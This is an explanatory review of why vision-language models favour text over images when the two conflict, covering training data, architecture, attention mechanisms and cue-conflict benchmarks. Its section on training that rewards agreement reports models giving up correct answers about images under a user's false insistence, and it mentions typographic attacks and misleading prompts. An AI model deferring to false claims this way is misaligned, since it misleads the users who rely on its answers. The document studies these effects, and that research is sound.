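# Why language-trained AI systems overweight text relative to perceptual evidence

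## What counts as a symbolic cue and when it is overweighted

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is built around a language model, a network trained on very large collections of writing to predict how a passage continues. Related systems connect the same kind of model to microphones or robot cameras. When the words and the image support different answers, these systems often give the answer that the words support, sometimes even when the image is clear and the words are false. Some robot policies do the opposite, neglecting the verbal instruction and acting on the scene. Researchers disagree about the cause of the pattern, its size, and whether it is a general preference.

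Here, a symbolic cue is information that comes in words, numbers or labels. Perceptual evidence is information that a system must extract from pixels, sound or another sensor signal. A cue conflict is a test in which the two support different answers.

### The parts of a vision-language model

Most VLMs have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that record what each small region looks like. A connector, here a two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of these vectors into one "visual token", a vector of the same length as those that represent pieces of words. The language backbone, an existing Qwen3 language model, then processes the visual and word tokens together.

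The backbone learns by next-token prediction, which means that training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In a VLM, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, developers leave the visual tokens out of the error score. The network therefore never has to predict an image, and the image matters to training only so far as it helps to predict words. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two stages that training usually follows. Developers first train only the connector, then tune the model on instructions and questions about images, and both stages reward only text output.

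The component that adds vision to a language model can be very small compared with the model's backbone. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter connector between the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 and two language models without vision, GLM 5.2 and 5.3. By contrast, Fuyu and Gemma 4 have no separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the backbone (*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026), and Qwen3.5 was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video (*Ovis-Embedding*, 2026).

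Where there is a separate encoder, it has often learned from text too. The best-known method is contrastive training, which Radford, Kim and colleagues used to build CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained two networks together, one to turn images into vectors and one to do the same for texts. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N image-text pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). Training moves the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N false pairings further apart. Afterwards a user can classify a picture by writing out candidate labels and picking the one whose vector is nearest to the picture's. CLIP matched an established image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark this way without using any of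 its 1.28 million labelled training images. It also learned to read printed words in pictures without being given that as a separate task.

### Prompt text, text in the image and the language prior

Three different things are called text bias. The most obvious is misleading text in the prompt. In an example from *Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user attaches a recording in which a manager sets a meeting for 9 a.m. and asks the assistant to schedule it for 8 a.m. "based on the manager's recording".

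Words can also appear in the image itself. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a street in Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands but everything else suggests North America. The model receives these words as pixels, but they count as a symbolic cue because the information is in their meaning. Typographic attacks exploit such cues, for example by putting a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple.

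The remaining case is the language prior, the answer a model would favour from the wording of the question alone, which can mislead even when nobody has written anything false. For a banana recoloured purple, the prior is yellow. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six VLMs for the colour of either "the banana" in a marked box or "the object". Naming an object that has a usual colour lowered by 0.04 to 0.09 the probability that a model reported the colour shown. This effect is modest, and the models still reported the altered colour on 64 to 79% of clean images. Errors were far more common in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), where five models averaged 17% accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, such as a well-known optical illusion redrawn so that its two circles really differ in size. Writing the subject's name into the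 picture cut the average to under 13%, so printed text can add to the error.

A single test item can easily make a preference for one word look like text-following. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, an accompanying document mentions a dog, and the model answers "dog". It may have followed the document, or it may favour "dog" whatever the source. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) paired each such item with its reverse, a dog in the photograph and a cat in the document. The four open models they tested named the same thing both times in 28 to 41% of pairs. For LLaVA-1.6, this was as common as consistently following the text (both about 41%).

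### When following the text is a mistake

Relying on text in an image is often justified. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, all 20 models located photographs more accurately with the original signs than with the signs erased, by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point score. When Li and colleagues replaced the signs with ones pointing to another place, the median error grew from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. A model that ignored signs would avoid this increase in error but lose the accuracy gained from the original signs.

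Calling a cue overweighted therefore requires a standard for how much it should count, and research on human perception supplies one. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, recount that psychologists first explained conflicts between the senses by the dominance of one sense, as when a voice seems to come from a ventriloquist's dummy. Later experiments showed that the dominant sense could change when what people saw was degraded. These results fit the ideal observer model, which weights each cue exactly by its reliability. For VLMs, Basavaraj and Chandel say that a legible document should win when the picture is so degraded that the model can barely make it out, but a bare assertion in a document should not overturn what a sharp picture shows. A model overweights a symbolic cue, then, when the cue moves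 its answer further than the cue's reliability justifies, given the reliability of the conflicting perceptual evidence.

A count of how often text wins (the modality preference) cannot establish overweighting without some measure of how reliable each source is. Xie and Alanwar varied the reliability of both sources. They asked six VLMs to locate a marker on a ruled line using a picture, which showed the marker as a more or less fuzzy blob, and a sentence, which gave its position as a narrower or wider range. All six models gave the picture more weight when they should have, but they adjusted at only 11 to 82% of the ideal observer's rate, and 39 to 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence. With a clean image and an exact sentence, one model made the opposite error and gave the image too much weight (70%).

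Basavaraj and Chandel, like Barua and colleagues, measure the strength of a text by how much it moves the model when the model has no other evidence. A model that believes any fluent sentence will treat every such sentence as strong evidence, so it can combine its sources correctly by this standard and still be gullible. The standard does not account for whether the writer of the text is reliable, or for which source the user asked the model to use. If a user asks for an answer from the recording, the answer should come from the recording.

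### "Blind faith in text"

The phrase comes from *Words or Vision* by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), which most later work on the subject uses as its point of reference. They tested ten VLMs from 2024 on 5,500 questions in four tasks, which covered everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures, and webpages whose brand the model had to identify. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions per question, a matching one that supported the right answer and a corrupted one that supported a wrong answer. For example, when a pizza had green pepper on it, the corrupted text mentioned broccoli. A third condition used irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. For webpages, the text was the page's code, into which Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name. A sentence before the text warned the models that the text might be wrong.

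Deng and colleagues had each model answer from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both. They kept the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differed, and checked which one the combined answer matched. The text preference ratio is the number of combined answers that match the text-only answer, divided by the number that match either. If 60 combined answers match the text-only answer, 20 match the image-only answer and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60/80, or 75%. The results with corrupted text, in per cent, were as follows:

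| Model | Accuracy on photographs, image only | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference: photographs | Text preference: documents | Text preference: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 71 | 27 | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet | 67 | 68 | 10 | 3 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku | 50 | 26 | 83 | 48 | 77 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79 | 29 | 86 | 88 | 84 |
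| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81 | 38 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83 | 43 | 68 | 83 | 68 |
| Phi-3.5 | 76 | 35 | 74 | 41 | 80 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76 | 49 | 59 | 57 | 61 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 | 51 | 29 | 37 | 70 |

The effect varied widely by model and task. False descriptions of photographs barely changed Claude Sonnet's accuracy but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's by 50 points. On webpages, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's did not fall. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 3% of conflicts over webpages and 70% of those over mathematics. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it does not capture all the lost accuracy. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B matched the image more often than the text but still lost 35 points.

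Matching text raised every model's accuracy on photographs, GPT-4o's from 78% to 89%. GPT-4o answered 90% of the photograph questions correctly from the matching text alone, so the descriptions were easier to use than the pictures. Following the text was therefore reasonable up to a point, but a relevant description in these tests was as likely to be false as true, and only comparing it with the image could show which. GPT-4o made some use of that comparison, following the text in 69% of conflicts when the text was right and 27% when it was wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 86% of conflicts in both cases. This lack of difference is better evidence of overweighting than a high ratio alone.

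Deng and colleagues then looked for what moves the ratio, mostly on the photographs.

- Prompt wording did little. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio from 16.8 to 14.2%.
- Model size helped somewhat. Under corrupted text the ratio fell from 86 to 74 to 68% as LLaVA-NeXT grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters, but the gap between its treatment of true and false text stopped widening after the first step.
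- Relevance raised the ratio. Clearly unrelated passages had little effect on photograph questions, whereas passages that a search engine ranked as most relevant to the question drew Molmo-7B-D to the text in over 10% of conflicts, though they said nothing about the picture.
- Token order mattered. Phi-3.5 relied more on the text when the text came before the image.

The finding on order has not held up well. Li and colleagues noticed that the task instructions and the warning had moved along with the text. They reproduced the effect on another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and then repeated the test with the instructions in a fixed position. Moving the image to the end lowered the share of image-based answers by 28.6 points under the original layout but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions stayed in place.

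The models tended to follow the text when they had high confidence in their text-only answer and low confidence in their image-only answer, and to follow the image when the opposite was true. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some of which paired images with false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy on the photograph questions with corrupted text from 29% to 71%. Its accuracy on images alone fell by two percentage points.

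Deng and colleagues offer a theorem as a possible explanation of the bias. If a model learns from N text-only and M multimodal examples, the upper bound on its expected error on multimodal data contains a penalty proportional to N/(N + M), and the bound for text contains one proportional to M/(N + M). N is usually far larger than M, so the guarantee for multimodal data is weaker. The explanation remains tentative because the theorem limits how large the errors can be but does not show which source a model will follow when the two conflict.

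### Four explanations

Later work has not settled on that suggestion, and there are now four competing positions. The first is that the preference for text comes from the training data. Text predicts the right answer so well during training that models learn to rely on it, and captions that repeat the words visible in a picture, the subject of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), teach even the vision encoder to look for writing. The second is that the preference comes from architecture and the order of training, because vision is added to a backbone that already handles language. Xie and Alanwar argue that such a head start determines which of two sufficient cues a network learns to use. Third, Barua and colleagues hold that models follow text mainly because it carries stronger evidence, since a passage states the answer while an image needs interpretation. On this view, a model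 can follow the text even if it gives visual evidence more weight. Finally, *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) argues that there is no general preference for text, because the favoured source changes with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the make-up of the evidence.

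## The training-data explanation: text predicts the answer

The first position is that models rely on text because it was the better predictor during training. A network learns to depend on whichever input makes the right output easiest to predict. If the text usually gave the answer, a model that follows the text when it conflicts with perceptual evidence is doing what worked in training.

The better a question's wording predicts the answer, the less a model gains by using the image. Let Y be the answer, Q the wording of the question and V the image. The entropy H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, left once the question is known. Using the image can lower a model's average error score by at most H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, V), which cannot exceed H(Y | Q). Suppose a question has two possible answers. If they are equally common in the training data, the question leaves one bit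 of uncertainty for the image to remove. If one answer is right 90% of the time, the question leaves 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. The gain does not vanish, so the explanation also requires that training ends, or the model settles into answering from the question alone, before it has learned to handle the exceptions.

Text may have had this predictive advantage at three stages of training. The captions that train vision encoders would encourage attention to words printed in an image, the questions and answers that teach a VLM to respond would strengthen its language prior, and later training for helpfulness would teach it to defer to the prompt.

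### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

If the caption of a book cover is the book's title, an encoder such as CLIP can match the two by reading the title, without learning what a book looks like. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin and colleagues measured how often this shortcut is available in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They ran text-recognition software on every image and counted the caption words it found there. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images, and a third of all images contained at least one word from their caption. Overall, about 15% of caption words appeared in the image, or 30% allowing for misread letters.

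*T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a smaller sample of 500 LAION pairs sorted by hand. About 40% of the images contained text related to the caption. In roughly half of these, or 21% of the sample, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption.

Lin and colleagues erased the words printed in images to test whether CLIP used them. Their software located the text in each image and filled the area in from the surrounding pixels. For images with text, the mean CLIP score, which measures the similarity between an image's vector and its caption's, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over part of a picture destroys other information too, so as a control they filled in areas where a different image had its text. This lowered the mean only to 0.326, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the words themselves. The drop is large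 for this dataset, because LAION's builders had discarded every pair that scored below 0.28. Some images scored higher once their text was gone, so printed words could also lower the score of a correct match.

To see what the captions teach, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION. With 12 million pairs, a model trained on a random sample reached 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A model trained only on images without text reached 40.9%, and one trained only on images with text reached 12.9%. Further models, trained on 3 million pairs each, showed that object recognition suffered mostly because captions repeated the text in the images. When the images contained text but the captions shared no words with it, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% from a random sample. When at least 30% of each caption's words also appeared in the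 image, accuracy fell to 3.1%.

The same data made models better at reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on 3 million images with text and on 3 million without. The images with text raised its score on questions about written words from 13.7% to 19.1%, but lowered its score on questions about ordinary photographs from 71.2% to 68.9%.

CLIP also helped to choose the data for later CLIP models. LAION's builders used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. Printed words raise the CLIP score, so this filter favoured images whose captions repeat the text in them. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on LAION. When Lin and colleagues showed both models plain images of single words, OpenCLIP matched the images to the words more strongly than the original did (0.368 against 0.317). In Conceptual 12M, which its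 builders filtered with rules instead of CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared in the image.

This loop probably strengthens the tendency, but the tendency can arise without it. A CLIP model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs scored 0.338 on the same test, higher than OpenAI's. The loop more clearly harms object recognition. Maini and colleagues masked the writing in 64 million LAION images, scored how well each masked image matched its caption, and dropped the lower-scoring half of the pairs. A model trained on the remaining pairs, with the original images restored, reached 32.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.3% for the full set and 25.7% for the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores.

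All of this concerns only the encoder. An encoder that responds strongly to printed words sends a strong signal about them to the language backbone, which may partly explain why typographic attacks work. But none of these experiments tested the retrained encoders inside a VLM on a cue conflict.

### What current training sets contain

LAION-2B dates from 2022, and many developers now have a VLM rewrite the captions in their training data. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) describes rewritten captions as standard for training image generators. Developers of VLMs use them too. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, a specially tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote longer captions for Qwen3-VL, covering the attributes, layout and context of what the image shows. Such a caption gives a model far more to learn about the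 picture than a book title does.

Web captions can still influence training after they are rewritten. The model that wrote Qwen3-VL's captions also saw the original web text, so some of its wording can carry over into the new captions. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, the multimodal stage of training uses rewritten captions, but the vision encoder still learns from the original web text.

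Rewritten captions can also be predictable in a new way, because many share the same opening words. Oh and colleagues compared several public sets and found that the hundred most common five-word openings covered 91% of the captions in PD12M. A model that learns to write such captions can predict their first words without using the image. The figure was 28% in Recap-DataComp, so the amount of repetition depends on how the developer instructs the captioning model.

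Captions have become more descriptive, but developers have also deliberately added data that trains models to read text in images. Qwen3-VL's data included 30 million images collected for text recognition, about 30 million synthetic ones in additional languages, and 7 million PDF documents. In trial runs described in the *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026), the model's backbone kept up with a comparison model on general images but lagged on documents and text recognition, so the developers raised the share of both above their natural proportions. General captions make up 64% of the roughly 121 million samples used to train *Penguin-VL* (2026), and documents are the largest part of the rest.

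Some of this material comes from LAION-2B, the collection that Lin and colleagues criticised. The *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of AndesVL, a model for mobile phones, searched LAION-2B for images rich in text and used them to train the model to read. They also added many images of meaningless English text to curb the model's tendency to make things up. This remedy fits the training-data explanation, because the model can't guess a meaningless string from its context and has to read it from the pixels.

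Most of the tokens a backbone learns to predict still have no accompanying image. The main training mixture in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* is 70% text and 30% image-text sequences, and visual tokens fill about 80% of each image-text sequence. Caption tokens therefore make up about 6% of all tokens, compared with 70% for plain text. If visual tokens are excluded from the training loss, as is usual, only about one in thirteen predicted tokens comes with an image.

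### Questions that a model can answer without the image

The language prior became a known problem soon after researchers began training models on questions about images. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan et al., 2025) recounts the history. In the original VQA dataset of 2015, models could score well by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Its successor, VQAv2, paired each question with two images that required different answers. Another version, VQA-CP, gave the training and test sets different distributions of answers, so that patterns learned from the wording of questions would fail on the test set.

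Later benchmarks have the same problem. Madaan and colleagues tested three models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters, on 23 of them and took the majority answer. To measure how well the models could do from text alone, they replaced each image with one from another question. They chose this over a blank image because blank images are unlike anything in training and can cause erratic behaviour. With the wrong image, the models beat chance by 35 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 on GQA (everyday scenes) and 12 on ChartQA. In one example, a model answered a question about the layers of the Earth when given a diagram of a brain.

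They also kept the image and swapped the question. On MMBench, a general test, the models beat chance by 41 points even with the wrong question, because one answer option often fitted the picture best. Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the image and the question. Two of these, POPE and MME, ask several yes-or-no questions about the same image, and the answer is "yes" to some and "no" to others.

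This complicates the training-data explanation. If models learn whichever shortcut the data offer, data like MMBench's should lead them to neglect the words, as some robot policies do when the scene reveals the task. The explanation predicts a preference for text only where text was the better predictor. Benchmarks are also test sets, so they show that models can exploit the wording but not where they learned to do so. Some of the text-only success comes from ordinary knowledge, such as knowing the layers of the Earth, and is not an error.

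Newer models show the same split between benchmarks. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open VLMs on nine benchmarks with and without the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems, average accuracy was 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. On RefCOCO, which asks for a description of a marked region, removing the image cut average accuracy from 73.5% to 1.6%. The share of correct answers that depended on the image was 73 to 74% for the smallest models and 68 to 70% for the largest, perhaps because a larger backbone has already learned more of the answers.

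Answering without an image is a clearer fault when the question requires one. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) blanked the images in 9,000 tests of nine open VLMs. In 18.6% of cases the output did not depend on the image. In another 28.1% the model's internal state reflected the blank image, but the model still made up an answer. This second behaviour rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version, but nearly disappeared in Qwen3-VL. The newer model keeps the same three-part design, so the improvement may well come from training. But its developers also changed the encoder and the connections to the backbone, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

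### Training that rewards agreement with the user

After a model has learned from images and text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences. This teaches it to follow instructions but can also teach it sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides text bias into corpus bias, which comes from associations in the pretraining text, and instruction bias, which comes from the later training to comply.

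Their benchmark has 4,026 items, built from about 800 images that violate common sense. One condition shows an unusual image with a neutral question, to measure corpus bias. Another shows an ordinary image with a prompt that asserts something false, to measure instruction bias. The last combines an unusual image with a prompt that asserts what one would normally expect. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 12 models, in per cent:

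| Model | Unusual image, multiple choice | False prompt, multiple choice | Both, multiple choice | Unusual image, open answer | False prompt, open answer | Both, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77 | 83 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 79 | 95 | 80 | 71 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 60 | 55 | 62 | 65 | 49 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62 | 70 | 51 | 58 | 63 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80 | 77 | 74 | 71 | 48 | 62 |
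| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 56 | 63 |

The false prompt's effect is easiest to judge by comparing results on the unusual images with and without it. In multiple choice, it changed accuracy by six points or less for nine of the 12 models, and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Seed 1.6 lost 11 to 12 points. The Qwen models' low open-answer scores on ordinary images are harder to interpret, because the task is to explain the scene under the false premise, and a model that does so is partly following instructions.

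The names of the two biases suggest causes that the evidence doesn't establish. Wang and colleagues distinguish the biases by test design, and did not compare models before and after instruction training. An error on an unusual image could also come from poor vision, and a model might accept a false prompt because it learned in pretraining that written statements are usually true.

The effects are much larger when the user argues. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started from 2,000 questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their VLMs answered correctly. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four messages in favour of it, one insisting on the answer, one arguing from invented visual details, one claiming expertise, and one appealing to emotion. After a single message, average accuracy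 fell from 100% to 51.8%, with models ranging from 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16.3% for GPT-4o mini.

Simple insistence contains no evidence about the picture, yet it cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 26.4%, while the three more elaborate messages left it at 80 to 87%. If GPT-4o had been weighing evidence, the invented details should have lowered its accuracy more. Deference to the user explains the pattern better, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong training in instruction-following may be responsible. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with an accuracy of 59.3% after insistence and 10.5% after the argument from visual details. Zhang and colleagues leave the underlying mechanism open. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and required a fixed answer format, which left little room to check a claim against the image. Adding an instruction to examine the image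 carefully helped the four commercial models by only 4 to 9 points.

Experiments that change the training give more direct evidence. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to undo much of one model's reliance on false text. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports a similar experiment with misleading users. Training on false prompts paired with truthful answers made a model defer less, but it also made the model resist users who corrected a real mistake. The model had apparently learned to discount users in general instead of checking what they said. Both experiments show that training data can shift the balance between text and image, but not that data created the original imbalance, since training can also correct a fault that has another cause.

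### Vision models that learn to read without captions

If encoders learn to read from captions that repeat printed words, an encoder trained without captions should read badly. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such encoders in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, using two billion web images and DINOv2, a method that learns from different views of the same picture. They also trained CLIP models on the same images with their captions. To compare the two, they connected each encoder to the same language model, kept the encoder fixed, and trained the rest to answer questions.

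At two billion parameters, the encoder trained without captions scored 26.8% on questions about text and charts, against 36.1% for CLIP. Fan and colleagues then changed only the choice of training images. Training on the 50.3% of the collection that contained any text raised the score to 33.2%, and training on only the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents raised it to 40.4%, above CLIP. Larger encoders and more training also narrowed the gap.

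This refutes the strong claim that encoders can read only because captions repeat the words in the picture. Writing is a regular visual pattern, and an encoder that sees enough of it learns to represent it. The training data still matters, because the share of images with text determined how well these encoders supported reading. The result also does not contradict the finding that repetitive captions harm object recognition, because Fan and colleagues did not examine that effect.

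Their tests also measured reading ability rather than the tendency to trust written text. A model can read a label correctly and still judge the object by its shape. None of the 16 benchmarks included cue conflicts, so the results don't show whether training an encoder without captions changes how readily a VLM follows printed words. And every encoder fed the same backbone, Llama-3 8B Instruct, which had learned from text before it received any visual input. Any preference for words it already had would have been present in all of these comparisons.

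## The architecture explanation: vision is added to a pretrained language model

According to the architecture explanation, the model would favour text even if text and images predicted the answer equally well, because its language backbone is trained before vision is added and because of how the network combines its inputs. If so, balancing the training data might reduce the preference for text but would not remove its cause.

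### How one input crowds out another

When two inputs each contain the answer, a network trained on both may learn to use only one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Modality Competition* for a simple network that has one small encoder per input and adds their outputs to score each class. Gradient descent trains both encoders together by repeatedly changing each weight in the direction that lowers the error.

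The weights start at small random values, so one encoder responds slightly more strongly to a given class. At this stage a response g grows by about ηAg^(q−1) per step, where η is the learning rate, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. A stronger response therefore grows faster, and the lead soon becomes large. Once the leading encoder has learned its feature, the network classifies the training examples correctly. This shrinks the error and the gradient that would have trained the other encoder, so that encoder's weights stay close to their initial values.

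To illustrate the effect, suppose a network chooses between two answers, and the text and the image always support the right one. The text pathway has strength t, which starts at 1.0, and the image pathway has strength v, which starts at 0.5. The network gives the right answer probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score is t³/3 + v³/3. With a learning rate of 1, each training step adds (1 − p)t² to t and (1 − p)v² to v.

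| Step | Text strength | Image strength | Probability of the right answer | Image strength when trained without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 2.11 |

After five steps, training has almost stopped, and the image pathway has reached only 0.75. Without text, the image pathway would have reached 2.11, enough to give the right answer a probability of 96%. If the text now supports the wrong answer, its contribution counts against the right one, and the network gives the right answer a probability of only about 1%, even though the text never predicted the answer better than the image did in training. Including some examples with false text in training would have kept the error high, so the image pathway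 would have kept learning. The success of fine-tuning on such examples therefore fits both this explanation and the training-data one.

Under the theorem, an input with a stronger signal is more likely to win, but even a much weaker one has some chance, and the winner can differ from class to class. Huang and colleagues also trained a network to classify items from images and text. After joint training, its image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognise, and its text encoder had similar losses on other classes. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain a consistent preference for text. A full explanation would also have to show why text usually starts with an advantage.

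### Why the language backbone starts ahead

A VLM starts training with a backbone that has already learned to predict words and a connector that is usually untrained. In *The Dominance of Text Space*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues propose that the backbone's internal space is rigid, so aligning the two inputs mostly means projecting vision into a space organised around text. In Xie and Alanwar's robot experiments, a policy never learned a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame, because the language pathway already fitted the data.

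However, the vision encoder is usually pretrained too, and Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it gives every input good features before joint training begins. If so, vision's disadvantage must come from how the backbone learns to use those features.

An experiment in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* supports this by comparing MetaCLIP, a pretrained encoder similar to CLIP, with an encoder trained from scratch alongside the rest of the model. The two encoders performed equally well when the backbone also started from scratch. When the backbone was a pretrained language model, MetaCLIP performed worse, mostly on reading, charts and questions that depend on visual detail. The proposed reason is that a language model that "already leans on text" has to reshape MetaCLIP's features, whereas a new encoder can adapt to the language model from its first update. The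 order of training therefore affects how much a model gains from an encoder, but the experiment did not test conflicts between textual and visual cues.

### Image keys and text keys

Other researchers have looked for the disadvantage inside trained models, in the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The score q·k/√d measures how well one token's query q matches another token's key k, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and each token adds up the other tokens' values using these weights. Softmax is exponential, so a token whose score is 2 higher than another's gets about seven times as much weight.

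The backbone learned its queries from text. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MaLoRA* that these queries therefore match text keys better than image keys. They compared image keys with text keys in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using a statistic that is zero when two sets have the same distribution. In the first layer, it was 0.57 to 0.95 between image keys and text keys, but at most 0.09 between two groups of the same kind of key.

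The difference between image keys and text keys doesn't by itself show that it causes text bias. To test its importance, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a small add-on that adjusts image keys and text keys separately, and a penalty that pulls the two sets closer. In an early layer, the statistic fell by only 0.03 to 0.18 from starting values of 0.44 to 0.93, so most of the separation remained. Text tokens attended more to image tokens in most layers, and accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary fine-tuning on every benchmark.

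Closer keys may not be the main reason for these gains. On a mathematics benchmark, adding only the penalty that pulls the keys together raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 0.06 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Training the add-on to distinguish image tokens from text tokens, without that penalty, raised it by 1.78 points, and the full method raised it by 2.65. For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the penalty alone raised accuracy by 1.67 points, so the distance between the keys may matter more in some models than in others.

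The effect was also small on questions with irrelevant text, which Zheng and colleagues took from Deng and colleagues. On photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.2%, compared with 71.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. On webpages, it rose from 0.9% to 3.0%. Scores this low suggest that something besides text bias, perhaps the answer format, also made the webpage questions hard.

A different mechanism involves vector length. Each layer adds an update to a token's vector, and the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unseen Bias* that visual tokens have much larger norms (lengths) than text tokens in a widely used type of backbone. Their theoretical analysis implies that visual tokens then change more slowly from layer to layer, which would put images at a disadvantage regardless of the training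 data.

### Attention heads that settle conflicts

Each layer runs many attention computations, known as heads, in parallel. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for the heads that influence whether a model follows the image or the text when the two conflict. They ran each model on the same question with the image alone, with the text alone, and with both in conflict. They then replaced one head's output in the conflict run with its output from the image-only run and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the image. They did the same with the text-only run. A head scored highly only if both replacements had the expected effect. Ten examples per model were enough to select 30 heads from more than 1,000.

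To steer a model towards the image, Pan and colleagues raised these heads' attention scores for image tokens by up to 30 and lowered their scores for text tokens by the same amount. This practically stops the most influential heads from attending to the text. They tested this on 2,000 conflicts between photographs and written descriptions.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Answers matching the image | Answers matching the text |
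|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47% | 42% |
| Instruction to answer from the image | 61% | 28% |
| 30 selected heads steered to the image | 80% | 5% |
| 30 selected heads steered to the text | 1% | 87% |

The other three models gave the image's answer in 30 to 33% of conflicts without steering and in 52 to 61% when steered towards the image. They had answered 82 to 87% of the questions correctly from the image alone, so steering recovered only part of the loss.

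Because the same heads can favour either source, the basic design does not force a model to follow text. Training must have set the default balance, although the intervention does not show how. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) offers a clue from five open models, in which some heads pushed the answer towards a false statement in the prompt, others resisted it, and the effects pushing towards it were more widespread.

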